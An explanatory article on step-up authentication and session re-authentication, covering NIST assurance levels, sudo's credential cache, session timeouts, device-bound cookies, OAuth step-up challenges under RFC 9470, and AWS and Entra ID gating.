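# Step-up authentication and re-authentication before sensitive operations

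## What step-up authentication is and what it defends against

In step-up authentication, an online service asks a logged-in user for fresher or stronger proof of identity before allowing a risky operation such as a payment, a password change or an administrator's command. For example, a bank customer logs in on her laptop in the morning to check her balance and stays logged in through the day. When she adds a new payee that afternoon, the bank asks her to put a finger on her phone's sensor before it saves the change. The morning login was enough for viewing the balance, but the bank requires more proof for a new payee because a stranger at her laptop could do far more harm by adding himself as a payee than by reading her balance.

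NatWest International's *How do I authenticate a transaction on Online banking?* lists four operations that require this extra confirmation: adding a payee, paying someone for the first time, raising a payment limit and changing the customer's mobile number. Customers who have registered a biometric confirm in the bank's phone app, and the others use a card reader. Changing the mobile number moves no money, but it is presumably on the list because whoever controls the number may receive the bank's later messages.

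### Sessions, factors and repeated logins

Step-up authentication exists because services use sessions. A session is the period after a login during which a service accepts requests without asking for credentials again. The service gives the browser or app a secret, usually in a cookie (a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each request), and treats any request that carries the secret as coming from the person who logged in. Sessions are convenient, but there is also a security argument for them. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for federal agencies, that people who must keep presenting credentials look for workarounds, such as software that remembers their PIN. A login then no longer shows that anybody meant to log in, or when they last did.

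At login, the person proves control of an authenticator, the device or software that holds the credential. A verifier checks the proof, and the relying party is the service that acts on the result, for example by carrying out a payment. A bank that runs its own login is both verifier and relying party, while other services leave the checking to a separate identity provider. Proofs come in three kinds, or factors: something known (a password), something held (a phone, a security key) and a bodily characteristic (a fingerprint, a face). Two passwords count as one factor because both are something known.

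Temoshok and colleagues accept a fingerprint or other biometric only together with a physical authenticator, partly because bodily features are not secrets (a photograph captures a face, and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch) and partly because matching is probabilistic. They allow at most one false match in 10,000, and they prefer that the person's own device make the comparison. In the bank example, the phone checks the finger and then uses a key stored on the phone to answer the bank, which never receives the print. The customer supplies two factors, the phone and the finger, in one gesture.

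Authentication establishes that a person controls the authenticators that belong to an account, while authorization is the decision to allow that account to do a particular thing. A bank can be sure that it is dealing with its customer and still refuse a transfer because it exceeds her daily limit. With step-up authentication, the decision to allow the transfer also depends on how well, and how recently, the customer proved who she was.

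Re-authentication means proving identity again during or at the end of a session, with the same credential or another. It is usually triggered by elapsed time. For example, an employee who returns to a payroll system after a long meeting may have to type her password before the page will respond, to confirm that she is still there and has not walked away without logging out. Step-up authentication is triggered by a particular operation. If the same employee has been reading payslips all morning and tries to change the bank account that receives her salary, the system may require a tap on her security key first.

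Sources define step-up authentication differently. Temoshok and colleagues use "step-up" only for raising a session to a higher level of assurance. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), an internet standard for requesting step-up, also covers cases where a service accepts the strength of the earlier login but requires a more recent one. By the broader definition, a website that asks for the same password again before changing an email address is both re-authenticating the user and stepping up, though only in freshness. Whether freshness alone is useful depends on who the attacker is.

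### What a fresh login stops, and what it does not

The simplest threat is an unattended computer that is still logged in. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, developer guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes someone who logs in on a public computer and forgets to log out. The next person to use it could change the password and take over the account. Asking for the current password stops this person, who has access only to the open session, unless the browser has saved the password and fills it in.

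A thief can also take over a session remotely. One way is to copy the session secret, for instance with a malicious script planted on a badly built page, and replay it from another computer. Another is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes the victim's browser send a request to a bank where she is logged in. In both cases the attacker can use the session but does not have the credential, so requiring a fresh login for an operation stops the attacker from performing it. The thief can still do anything that does not require a fresh login, such as reading statements.

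If the bank responds to a successful check by trusting the existing session more, a thief with a copy of the session secret also gains that trust when the real customer passes the check. OWASP's advice to invalidate sessions after re-authentication and issue new tokens makes sense for this reason.

Requiring a recent login does not protect against a stolen password, because the thief can log in with it and enter it again when the service asks. Only requiring a different factor makes the attack harder, and the thief may be able to trick the owner into providing that too.

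Malware on the customer's own computer is harder to defend against, because it works inside her session and can wait until she has logged in. Temoshok and colleagues recommend hardware authenticators that need a physical action, such as pressing a button, for every authentication. They use the term "authentication intent" for requiring the person to respond explicitly to each request, which makes it difficult for malware to use a plugged-in security key without her knowledge. But malware can still replace the electrician's account number with another just before she touches the sensor. The login then succeeds, because she did approve it with her own finger on her own phone, and the money goes to the wrong account. A fresh login does not prevent this. The remedy has to tie the approval to the payee and the amount, and show them to her on a screen that the malware cannot alter.

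The last threat comes from the legitimate customer, who may make a payment and later deny it. Protection against this kind of false denial is called non-repudiation. A fresh login gives the bank a record that somebody used the customer's authenticator at a particular time, but by itself that record does not establish that she approved this payment to this payee. Temoshok and colleagues note that a digital signature supports non-repudiation and that a message authentication code, a checksum computed with a key that both sides hold, does not. The bank could have computed the checksum itself, whereas only the holder of the private key can produce the signature. The one-time codes that many authenticator apps display also depend on a shared key.

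Step-up authentication does not help when a customer willingly hands over her credentials or works with the attacker. Temoshok and colleagues write that authentication can do virtually nothing about collusion.

### Assurance levels and phishing resistance

NIST grades logins on three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, according to how confident a service can be that the person logging in controls the account's authenticators. A separate scale grades how carefully the account holder's real-life identity was checked.

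| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Basic | High | Very high |
| Proof | One factor, for example a password | Two different factors | Two different factors, one of them a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; the service must offer it as an option | Required |
| Explicit response to each request (authentication intent) | Not required | Recommended | Required |
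| Key may leave the device | Yes | Yes | No |

AAL3 does not allow keys to be exported, which rules out credentials that sync between a person's phone and laptop. The levels also limit how long a session can last, from 30 days at AAL1 down to 12 hours at AAL3.

A session's assurance level can't exceed that of the authentication behind it. A customer who logs in with only a password has an AAL1 session, and a fingerprint check on her phone could raise it to AAL2 if the bank's app meets the technical requirements. If she had logged in with both password and phone that morning, a fingerprint check in the afternoon would reauthenticate her without raising the level, which would still help protect against a stranger using her laptop.

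Outside NIST's scheme, there is no agreed ranking of authentication methods. Bertocci and Campbell call "step up" and "authentication level" metaphors, and warn that they imply no absolute ranking. A service accepts some methods for a given request and rejects others, and stepping up means switching from a rejected method to an accepted one.

The table lists "phishing-resistant" authentication as a requirement at AAL3. Phishing lures a person to a counterfeit of a real service to capture what she enters there. Temoshok and colleagues call an authentication protocol phishing-resistant if, without relying on the person's vigilance, it keeps secrets and valid login responses from reaching the impostor. A code typed by hand fails this test, even though it works only once, because nothing in the code ties it to the page where it was typed. If a bank customer types her password and a six-digit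 code into a fake page, the attacker's software can pass both to the real bank within seconds, and the bank will accept them and open a session for the attacker.

Cryptographic authenticators can supply that link in two ways. In verifier name binding, the authenticator selects its key using the authenticated domain name of the site requesting authentication. A fake site has a different name, so the authenticator has no key for it, even if the customer doesn't notice the misspelled address. Passkeys, which are key pairs that each belong to one website or app, work this way. In channel binding, the authenticator signs data unique to the particular encrypted connection, so the signature is useless on any other connection. US government smart cards do this. Temoshok and colleagues accept both methods but consider channel binding more secure, because it holds up even if the attacker has obtained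 a certificate in the real site's name.

The protection only covers impostor services. It does not help a person who touches her security key on the bank's genuine site to approve a payment that malware has altered or a caller has talked her into.

### Access tokens and the programs that carry them

Many requests to a service come from programs acting for a person, such as a budgeting app that reads her transactions or a printing service that fetches her photos. People used to give these programs their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The program had to store the password, it gained overly broad access to the account, and the owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program.

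OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that a program presents to a service to show what it has been allowed to do. Four parties take part. The resource owner is usually a person, here the owner of the photos. The client is the program that wants access to them, here the printing service. The authorization server logs the owner in, obtains her approval and issues the token. The resource server holds the photos and checks the token on each request. The owner types her password only at the authorization server, so the printing service never sees it. The token has a limited scope and lifetime, and the client often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the owner again.

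This division of labour creates a difficulty for step-up authentication because the resource server receives the risky request but did not authenticate the person and has only the token to rely on. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services to treat an access token, without other signals, as a sign that the person is present, since the token may remain valid long after the person has closed the application and left. The resource server may also be the only party that can determine whether a request is risky. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that requires stronger authentication for purchases above a threshold, which it calculates by a method the authorization server cannot see. The resource server therefore needs a way to reject a valid token and specify what further proof it requires, so that the client can send the person back to the authorization server to provide it.

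The designer of a step-up check must settle when to ask for proof, what proof to require, exactly what the person is approving, and who could have produced the approval. A design can get some of these right and others wrong. For example, a bank may ask for a phishing-resistant key at the right moment but fail to tie the customer's touch of the key to the payee she intended. The same four questions arise when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with the user's access, is acting in the session. The user may be away from the screen when the request goes out, and the agent may be able to reach the channel through which the service asks for approval.

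## How long a login is trusted: sudo and session timeouts

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, an administrator usually works from an ordinary account and uses the sudo program to run single commands as root, the account that can change anything on the machine. Although she is already logged in, sudo asks for her password before running a command, then lets her run more commands for a few minutes without asking again. Any service with a step-up check has to choose how long a successful check stays valid, and sudo's mechanism is simple enough to describe in full.

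### Inside sudo's credential cache

Suppose the administrator installs a program at 10:00. Sudo looks for a recent record of her authentication, finds none and asks for a password. By default it asks for her own password rather than root's, so colleagues don't have to share the root password. If the password is right, sudo writes a time-stamp record to a directory that only root can write to, and runs the command. At 10:03 she restarts a web server, again through sudo. Sudo finds the record, which is less than five minutes old, and runs the command without asking for a password. It also updates the record's time to 10:03. If she doesn't use sudo again before 10:08, the record expires and her next sudo command prompts for a password again.

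Miller (2023), in *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, the manual page for the record's format, sets out what sudo stores:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| ID of the account whose password the user typed | A password for one account does not count for another |
| Terminal device number | A password typed in one terminal window does not count in another |
| Terminal session ID | The record does not carry over to another session on the same terminal |
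| Start time of the session's first process | An old record does not match after a logout and a new login |
| Time of the last sudo command | Sudo compares it with the timeout |
| "Disabled" flag | The command `sudo -k` sets it to cancel the record early |

Sudo records the session ID and start time because a computer can give the same terminal number to a later login. Without them, someone who got into the same account on that terminal number a minute after the user logged out could use that user's record. Even with the start time, Miller claims only that sudo prevents such reuse "in most cases", and some systems have no easy way to look up when a process started.

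The original sudo has a default timeout of five minutes. Ubuntu's *sudoers_timestamp*, the same manual page as shipped with Ubuntu 24.04, gives fifteen. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the manual for sudo's policy file, setting the timeout to 0 makes sudo ask for a password every time, and a negative value keeps the record valid until the machine restarts.

A separate setting controls where sudo accepts an earlier password entry. By default, sudo keeps one authentication record per terminal. The "ppid" type ties the record to the parent process, usually the shell, so a script that calls sudo has to authenticate separately. The "global" type uses one record for all of the user's logins, so a password typed in one window counts in every other. The "kernel" type, available only on OpenBSD, stores the time stamp in the kernel instead of a file and limits the timeout to 60 minutes.

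Because every sudo command restarts the clock, an administrator who runs one every four minutes could work all day on a single password. The record also doesn't include which command she entered the password for, so a password given for a harmless update covers any other command the policy allows her. Under the default setting, it also covers programs she starts in the same terminal. A malicious installation script could call sudo within the five minutes without a prompt, and an AI agent running in that terminal would have the same access. Setting the timeout to 0 closes this gap but requires a password for every sudo command.

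### A flaw in the clock, and one in the record

Until 2013 a user could defeat the timeout by changing the computer's clock. As Sudo's *Authentication bypass when clock is reset* describes, the user first ran `sudo -k`, which at that time cancelled a record by resetting its time stamp to the start of 1970, when Unix time begins. The user then set the clock to the first hour of that year, which made the cancelled record look fresh, and sudo ran commands without a password. The attack required an account that had permission to use sudo and had authenticated before, and it allowed only commands that the policy already permitted. But somebody at an administrator's unattended desktop, where ordinary users can often set the clock, could use it to run those commands without her password. Miller (2013) announced the corrected versions, 1.8.6p7 and 1.7.10p7, in *CVE request*.

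When it can, current sudo uses a monotonic clock, which never moves backwards, instead of the ordinary clock. Where possible, it chooses one that keeps running while the machine sleeps, so the five-minute timeout continues when a laptop's lid is closed. Cancelling a record now sets a flag that applies whatever the date. Sudo also ignores records from before the last restart, and it rejects and logs any time stamp further in the future than twice the timeout.

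Sudo-rs is a rewrite of sudo in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) describes a flaw in it that memory protection would not catch. Some administrators configure sudo to ask for the password of the account that will run the command, instead of the user's own. With that setting, sudo-rs from version 0.2.5 until the fix in 0.2.10 recorded the user's own account as authenticated, instead of the account whose password the user had typed. Someone who knew the password of a less privileged account could enter it once and then, while the record lasted, potentially run a command as a more privileged account without that account's password.

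### Overall and inactivity limits

Sudo's timeout counts only from the last use. Web services commonly run two clocks. An overall timeout limits how long a session can last after a login or re-authentication, however busy the user is. An inactivity timeout ends a session after a period in which the user does nothing. Under the NIST rules, activity restarts only the inactivity clock, while a successful re-authentication restarts both. Temoshok and colleagues give these figures:

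| | Overall limit | Inactivity limit | Needed to resume after the inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days | Optional | One factor |
| AAL2 | 24 hours | 1 hour | A password or a biometric, if the overall limit has not passed |
| AAL3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes | Both factors, as at the first login |

Only the 12-hour limit at AAL3 is mandatory. The other figures are recommendations, but a service must set a definite overall limit at every level, and agencies must document the limits they choose. Temoshok and colleagues allow the limits to vary with the setting, such as whether an employer manages the computer.

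The relaxed rule at AAL2 lets people resume a session after a break without a full login. Suppose an employee logs in at 9:00 with a password and a security key, and leaves her desk from 12:00 to 13:30. The service has stopped accepting requests from her browser, but the browser still holds the session secret from the morning, so the service may accept that secret with just her password or her fingerprint. Re-authenticating also restarts the 24-hour overall limit. If she does not re-authenticate again by 13:30 the next day, she needs both factors.

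The service has to time the session itself. Browsers delete cookies after an expiry date, but Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from relying on this to end a session. A thief who has copied the cookie into another program can ignore the expiry date.

When a separate identity provider handles logins, a short timeout may not make the user log in again. The service and the identity provider keep separate sessions. When its session expires, the service sends the user's browser back to the identity provider. If the identity provider's session is still active, it can confirm her identity without asking her anything, and the service receives a new confirmation based on a login that may be hours old. The identity provider can include the time of the actual login, and Temoshok and colleagues leave it to the service to decide whether that is recent enough.

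### Sudo mode on a website

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, adapted sudo's idea for the web. Its "sudo mode" (GitHub, 2013) asked users to confirm their password before dangerous actions such as adding an email address, but a user who performed many such actions would see a prompt only every few hours.

GitHub's current documentation, *Sudo mode*, gives the period as two hours and says that any sensitive action during that time restarts it. The list of protected actions has also grown, and includes deleting the account, adding an SSH key (a credential for connecting to GitHub from a program), creating a personal access token, changing a team's members and viewing the account's recovery codes. Several of these would let an intruder keep access after the session ended. For example, someone who adds his own SSH key during a ten-minute visit can come back the next day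 without the session. A session time limit restricts an intruder only if he can't use the session to create permanent access, so these are the right actions to protect.

The protection this prompt gives depends on which method the user chooses. GitHub accepts a passkey, a security key, its phone app, a code from an authenticator app or the password, and it emails a code to people who log in through a social account. It does not accept text messages. A password does not stop someone who has stolen it, and an emailed code does little to stop a stranger at an unlocked laptop if the owner's mailbox is open on it.

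When a company manages its employees' GitHub accounts, the employees have no GitHub credentials and so see no sudo-mode prompt. A GitHub feature in public preview, Proof of Presence, sends them to the company's identity provider to authenticate again before a sensitive action goes through. It works only with Microsoft's Entra ID.

Two hours is much longer than sudo's five minutes. Unless the site replaces the session secret after the prompt, a thief who has already copied it could use the elevated access too.

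### What a shorter limit takes from a thief

A simple model shows how much a time limit does against session theft. Suppose a service ends every session after a fixed period L, and a thief copies the session secret at a random moment in that period. If every moment is equally likely, the time left to him ranges evenly from zero to L and averages L/2. The chance that he has at least m minutes is 1 − m/L. For an 8-hour session, a 1-hour session and a 5-minute window of elevated access like sudo's, that gives:

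| Limit | Average time left | Chance of at least 1 minute | Chance of at least 5 minutes | Chance of at least 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99.8% | 99.0% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 98.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting the session from eight hours to one reduces the average time a thief can use a stolen cookie by a factor of eight. But it barely lowers his chance of success if he needs only a minute, which is enough for a program that uses each stolen cookie as it arrives, for example to copy a mailbox or register a new key. The shorter limit does hinder a thief who works by hand and needs a few hours to look around.

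The model understates how long a thief can have access. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that copies the cookies already in a browser or waits for the user to log in to new accounts. A cookie copied just after login gives the thief the full eight hours or the full hour, twice the average in the table. As long as the malware stays on the victim's machine, it can also copy the new cookie each time she logs in again.

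Ackerman and colleagues also report that thieves often bundle, trade or sell the access they steal. Time limits work well against this. A cookie that reaches a buyer the day after the theft will have expired under a 1-hour or an 8-hour limit, but will probably still work under a 30-day limit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from shortening the limit from weeks to a working day, and much less from shortening it further to an hour.

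The 5-minute row assumes that the theft happens while elevated access is open. If an administrator opens three windows of exactly five minutes each in an eight-hour day, they cover 15 of 480 minutes, so a theft at a random moment has about a 3% chance of falling in one. At any other time, the thief has to pass the prompt. This is much stronger protection than a short session because elevated access is closed almost all day. The protection is weaker if each use restarts the window, as in sudo and on GitHub, because a thief who gets in can keep the window open by continuing to use it.

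An inactivity limit protects against a stranger who finds a laptop after its owner has been away for a while. It does not stop a remote thief, whose program can send a harmless request every few minutes that the service counts as activity.

### Binding a session to a device

All of these limits restrict how long a copied session secret works, but until it expires it works on any computer. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a web standard that Google designed with Microsoft, makes the copy useless elsewhere. When the user logs in, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which on Windows is a chip called the Trusted Platform Module. The private key cannot leave the machine, and the site receives only the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies. When one expires, the browser proves that it still holds the private key and receives a new cookie, without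 the user noticing.

Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it. If a site's cookies lasted ten minutes, a thief who copied one at a random moment could use it for five minutes on average, while the owner might stay logged in for weeks. An ordinary timeout that short would make the user log in every ten minutes.

Ackerman and colleagues say that Google saw a significant reduction in session theft among protected sessions during an early rollout. They publish no figures and work for the company that built the system, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is sound against the theft they describe, since they argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from reading a browser's cookies on any operating system.

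DBSC does not prevent every misuse of a session. Malware that stays on the computer can act through the browser there or keep copying each new cookie. A stranger at an unlocked laptop is already using the device the session is bound to. A phisher who tricks the user into giving him a valid login starts a session on his own computer, so DBSC binds the session to that computer. Sites must also add support for registering keys and renewing cookies. Single sign-on, where one login at an identity provider opens many services, is another gap. Ackerman and colleagues list binding those services' sessions to the identity provider's original key as future work.

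Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) moved from trials into general use on Windows in 2026. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, names Chrome 145 as the first version to include it, while Ackerman and colleagues, writing in April, name Chrome 146 and promise macOS support in a later release. On 28 May, Google made DBSC generally available for personal and business Google accounts in Chrome on Windows (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). It is on by default for these accounts, and neither users nor administrators can switch it off.

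Temoshok and colleagues advise against keeping an ordinary session secret after the browser restarts, but allow it for a secret whose possession the browser proves cryptographically. They also let services set longer timeouts for device-bound sessions, provided that the services enforce those timeouts.

### Whether to make people log in more often

Frequent logins cut off a thief who needs hours of access, limit the damage from a session left open on a shared computer, and give the service regular evidence that the account holder is still there.

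Under a 1-hour overall limit, an employee logs in about eight times in a working day instead of once. According to the table, the seven extra logins lower the chance of success for a thief who needs five minutes from 99% to 92%, and they make no difference to someone who buys the cookie the next day. Frequent logins also become less useful when people automate them, because a program then does the hourly confirmation instead of the employee. Prompts that appear all day may also train people to approve without reading.

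For most services, then, requiring a login every hour isn't worth the interruption. An overall session limit of about a day makes most resold cookies useless, and an inactivity limit protects unattended laptops while interrupting people only after a break. Where the site and browser support it, device binding protects against copied cookies without any prompt. The remaining prompts are better reserved for specific sensitive operations. An administrator who adds a new key twice a month loses a few seconds each time she confirms it, and the confirmation stops a thief who has only her session, no matter how long after login he stole it.

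## How a service demands a fresher or stronger login

A website that runs its own login can show a password box whenever a user tries something sensitive. An API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service, cannot do this because it has no page to show. It can only check the client's access token, so if the login that produced the token was too old or too weak, the API has to refuse the request in a form the client can act on. Bertocci and Campbell standardised this kind of refusal in RFC 9470, published in September 2023, which adds one error code and two parameters to OAuth's existing refusals.

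### The exchange, message by message

Suppose an employee logs in to a payroll web app at 09:00 with a password. The web app is the OAuth client, the payroll API is the resource server, and her employer's login server is the authorization server. At 09:40 the app uses its refresh token to get a new access token, without involving her. At 09:47 she enters a new bank account for her salary, and the app sends this request:

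```
PUT /salary-account HTTP/1.1
Host: payroll.example
Authorization: Bearer OLD-TOKEN
```

For this operation the API requires a login with a security key in the last 600 seconds. It reads two claims (named pieces of information) in the token: `auth_time`, the time of her last login, and `acr`, the kind of login. She logged in 47 minutes ago, which is 2,820 seconds, and used only a password. The API refuses:

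```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="Recent security-key login required",
  acr_values="urn:example:security-key", max_age="600"
```

The `max_age` parameter sets the maximum acceptable age of the login in seconds, and `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. Here, "acr" stands for "authentication context class reference", a label for a set of login methods that the parties treat as equivalent. An API may send either parameter or both, and may also name a permission the token lacks. The standard does not specify how the API decides what a request needs, so it could use a fixed list or a risk score.

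The app copies both parameters into a new authorization request and sends the employee's browser to the login server with it. Without the fields that play no part here, the request looks like this:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code&client_id=payroll-web
  &scope=payroll&acr_values=urn:example:security-key
  &max_age=600 HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
```

At 09:48 she touches her security key. The login server sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code, and the app exchanges the code for a new access token.

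| Claim | Meaning | Old token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `auth_time` | When she last logged in | 09:00 | 09:48 |
| `acr` | What kind of login it was | Password | Security key |
| `iat` | When the server issued the token | 09:40 | 09:48 |
| `exp` | When the token expires | 10:40 | 10:48 |

The app then repeats its original request with the new token. The request arrives 20 seconds after she touched the key, and the API changes the account.

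The API has to measure the login's age from `auth_time`, not `iat`. At 09:47 the old token was only seven minutes old, which is under the limit, but the employee had not logged in since 09:00. Bertocci and Campbell note that renewing a token leaves `auth_time` and `acr` unchanged, so a client can't make a login look fresh by renewing. They also count only an "active" login, in which the user responds to a prompt, so the login time does not reset when the login server silently confirms an existing session.

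She may still see no prompt at 09:47. If she had used her security key at 09:42 to open another application through the same login server, that five-minute-old login would satisfy the request, and the server could issue a new token immediately. `max_age` limits the age of a login, whichever application she logged in to, so it doesn't guarantee that she saw a prompt about the salary account.

### Freshness is easier to demand than strength

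RFC 9470 borrows both parameters from OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Under the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the two are not equally binding. If the last login is older than `max_age`, the server must attempt to re-authenticate the user, and it must report the time of the login in its response so that the party that asked can check the result. If `max_age` is 0, the server should prompt every time.

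`acr_values` only expresses a preference. Under OpenID Connect, the login server may try to meet the requested level. If it can't, it should report the level the session has, though it doesn't have to include `acr` in its response. If the employee has no security key, she could log in with her password again, and the server would treat that as a success.

OpenID Connect also has a stricter form, in which the client marks `acr` as "essential" in a separate `claims` parameter. The server must then match one of the requested values or treat the login as failed. But servers don't have to support the `claims` parameter, and the rule applies to the ID token, a signed statement about the login that goes to the client, while the payroll API receives the access token. The standard does not define what happens if a client requests specific values in both ways.

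Bertocci and Campbell close part of this gap for access tokens by recommending that the login server treat a requested `acr` as necessary and return an `unmet_authentication_requirements` error if it can't meet that requirement. This is a "should" in the standard, not a "must", so an API still can't treat a new token as evidence of a stronger login.

The request also travels through the user's browser, so someone who controls the browser could delete `max_age=600` from the address before the login server receives it. The server would then see an ordinary request from a logged-in user, and might issue a token that still gives 09:00 as the login time. This doesn't help the attacker as long as the API checks the token again on the retry. Security depends on that check because the parameters only instruct honest clients and servers.

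### What the API checks, and what happens to the old token

The API has to confirm that the token is genuine, unexpired and intended for it, then compare `auth_time` with its own clock and `acr` with a list of accepted values. It can read the claims directly if the token is a JSON Web Token, a signed text format, or it can send the token to the login server and ask for them. It needs a list because `acr` values have no standard order and mean only what the parties have agreed. OpenID Connect does define one value, "0", which for historical reasons means no confidence that the same person is there. The standard advises against accepting such a login for anything of monetary value.

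A token may also lack these claims. Ping Identity's PingAuthorize software, which performs this check for APIs, can't judge the strength of a login without both claims, so the company tells customers to configure their login server to include them. An API should refuse a token that is missing either claim, since otherwise a token from an older or badly configured login server would pass a check that a properly labelled password login fails.

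RFC 9470 allows an API to send a step-up challenge before it has checked that the token is valid, but the API then reveals its login requirements to anyone who sends a request. If the API demands a stronger login from some users than from others, the difference may also show an attacker which accounts have the most power and are worth phishing.

The exchange does not cancel the old token. Bertocci and Campbell say a client should keep both tokens when the sensitive operation needs a short-lived one, because using that token for everything would mean prompting the user repeatedly. The payroll app could use the old token to display payslips until 10:40 and the new one only to change the salary account. It has to remember what it obtained each token for, because OAuth forbids clients to look inside access tokens.

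Leaving the old token unchanged also has a security benefit. A thief who copied it at 09:45 gains nothing when the employee touches her key at 09:48, because his copy still gives 09:00 as the login time. But a thief who copied the login server's session cookie could request his own token within ten minutes of her 09:48 login, and `max_age=600` would not require a prompt. To stop him, an API has to set a much shorter limit or require approval of the particular transaction.

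### Gates at the cloud providers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, lets administrators put the age of a login into its permission rules. AWS uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login with at least two factors, as the test. A sample policy on the security blog of AWS lets users start, list and stop virtual servers freely, but lets them terminate a server only under this condition:

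```
"Condition": {"NumericLessThan": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "300"}}
```

A user who wants to terminate a server first asks AWS for temporary credentials, giving the ID of her MFA device and the code it displays. She, or a program she runs, then has 300 seconds to terminate servers with those credentials. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives an example of a looser rule that lets users remove their own MFA device if they passed an MFA check in the last 3,600 seconds. An hour is a generous limit for an action that removes the protection the rule depends on.

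According to AWS's *Secure API access with MFA*, a user whose login is too old gets the same "access denied" error as for any other forbidden request, rather than the kind of challenge that RFC 9470 defines. The user or her program has to know that a new code would help. AWS's MFA check also doesn't work with U2F security keys (an early standard for phishing-resistant keys), so users have to type a code that a phisher could relay. It doesn't cover employees who log in to AWS through their company's identity provider either, because AWS can't determine whether that provider required MFA.

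Microsoft's Entra ID, which handles employee logins for companies, has its own kind of login challenge, based on authentication contexts. An authentication context is a label, such as `c25`, that an administrator attaches to a set of login requirements. *Conditional Access authentication context now in public preview* (Simons, 2021) announced the feature in May 2021, two years before RFC 9470, as a way for apps to trigger a policy when a user reaches sensitive data or actions. According to Microsoft's *Developer guide to Conditional Access authentication context*, the application keeps a list of which operations need which label. On each sensitive request, the API looks for the label in the token's `acrs` claim and sends a challenge if it is absent.

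That challenge is a 401 refusal like the one in RFC 9470, but Microsoft uses a different error code, `insufficient_claims`, and encodes the requirement in a `claims` parameter. Microsoft's *Claims challenges, claims requests and client capabilities* gives the decoded form for this label:

```
{"access_token":{"acrs":{"essential":true,"value":"c25"}}}
```

This resembles the strict form of OpenID Connect, except that the requested label goes in the access token, which the API reads. Microsoft also lets a client declare that it can handle such challenges. The declaration appears in the token, so the API can avoid sending a challenge to a client that can't handle it. RFC 9470 lets login servers advertise their support but defines no such declaration for clients.

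Entra uses the same labels to protect some of its own administration, and calls this feature "protected actions". Microsoft limits it to a short list of permissions, mostly for changing the login rules, settings for access between organisations, and the list of trusted network locations. An intruder who could edit the login rules could switch off the requirement blocking them. Permanent deletion is also on the list. Entra keeps most deleted objects, such as user accounts, in a recycle bin for 30 days, but nobody can restore them after a permanent deletion.

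When an administrator opens a protected login rule in Microsoft Entra, the page shows it with editing disabled and a link to re-authenticate. After she uses her security key, she can edit it. However, Microsoft says that a user who met the requirement earlier in the same session may see no prompt. By default, a protected action checks the strength of the login but not its age. An administrator who also wants to require a recent login has to add a limit on login age, called sign-in frequency.

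### Gating a page, a call or a role

Cloud providers also place the check on a role, a bundle of permissions that a user takes on for a while. In Entra's Privileged Identity Management, an administrator may be eligible for a powerful role without holding it. She activates the role when she needs it and loses it when the activation expires. This practice is called just-in-time access. According to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*, a company can set the maximum activation to between one and 24 hours. Microsoft's *Rules in PIM* lists what the company can require at activation, including MFA, a written justification, a ticket number or a login that meets an authentication context.

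| Where the gate is | When the check runs | What one successful check covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page | When the user opens the page or presses a button | Whatever the page offers | Programs that call the API directly bypass it |
| An API call | On every protected request, from any program | Protected calls that accept the same login, until it is too old | Every client has to handle the refusal |
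| A role | When the user takes on the role | Everything the role permits, until it expires | No check on later actions |

The API call is the best place for the gate in most cases, because it covers every client and the prompt appears only when someone attempts the operation. A page can still warn the user early, as Entra's disabled editing does, as long as the API enforces the same rule. A role gate suits an administrator who has too many permissions to protect one by one. Unlike a gate on individual calls, it also prevents an intruder from using an unactivated role until he passes the activation check.

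The value of a role gate depends largely on how long the role stays active. A four-hour activation covers half of an eight-hour day, so a thief who takes over the session at a random moment has a 50% chance of finding the role active. Three five-minute sudo windows would cover about 3% of the same day. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many of the organisations it examined set the maximum above four hours, and that users often leave the setting unchanged although they could choose a shorter time. The firm does not give a count, and companies that pay for a security assessment may not be typical.

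Compass Security also warns against relying only on the built-in MFA requirement at activation. In its scenario, an attacker has already stolen tokens for Microsoft's administration portal. This attacker may be able to activate the role without a prompt if the requirement accepts an MFA login from earlier in the session, as protected actions can. A company can avoid this by requiring an authentication context whose policy demands a recent, phishing-resistant login.

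### Ungated paths, broad elevation and endless prompts

The most basic failure is protecting a web page but not the API beside it. AWS describes a policy that requires MFA in its web console but not in its command-line tool. The tool often signs requests with long-term access keys, and these requests contain no MFA information. A rule that denies requests where MFA is "false" doesn't block them, because the field is missing. It is safer to allow requests only where MFA is "true", since a missing field doesn't match. Administrators should test either kind of rule with a long-term key as well as in the console.

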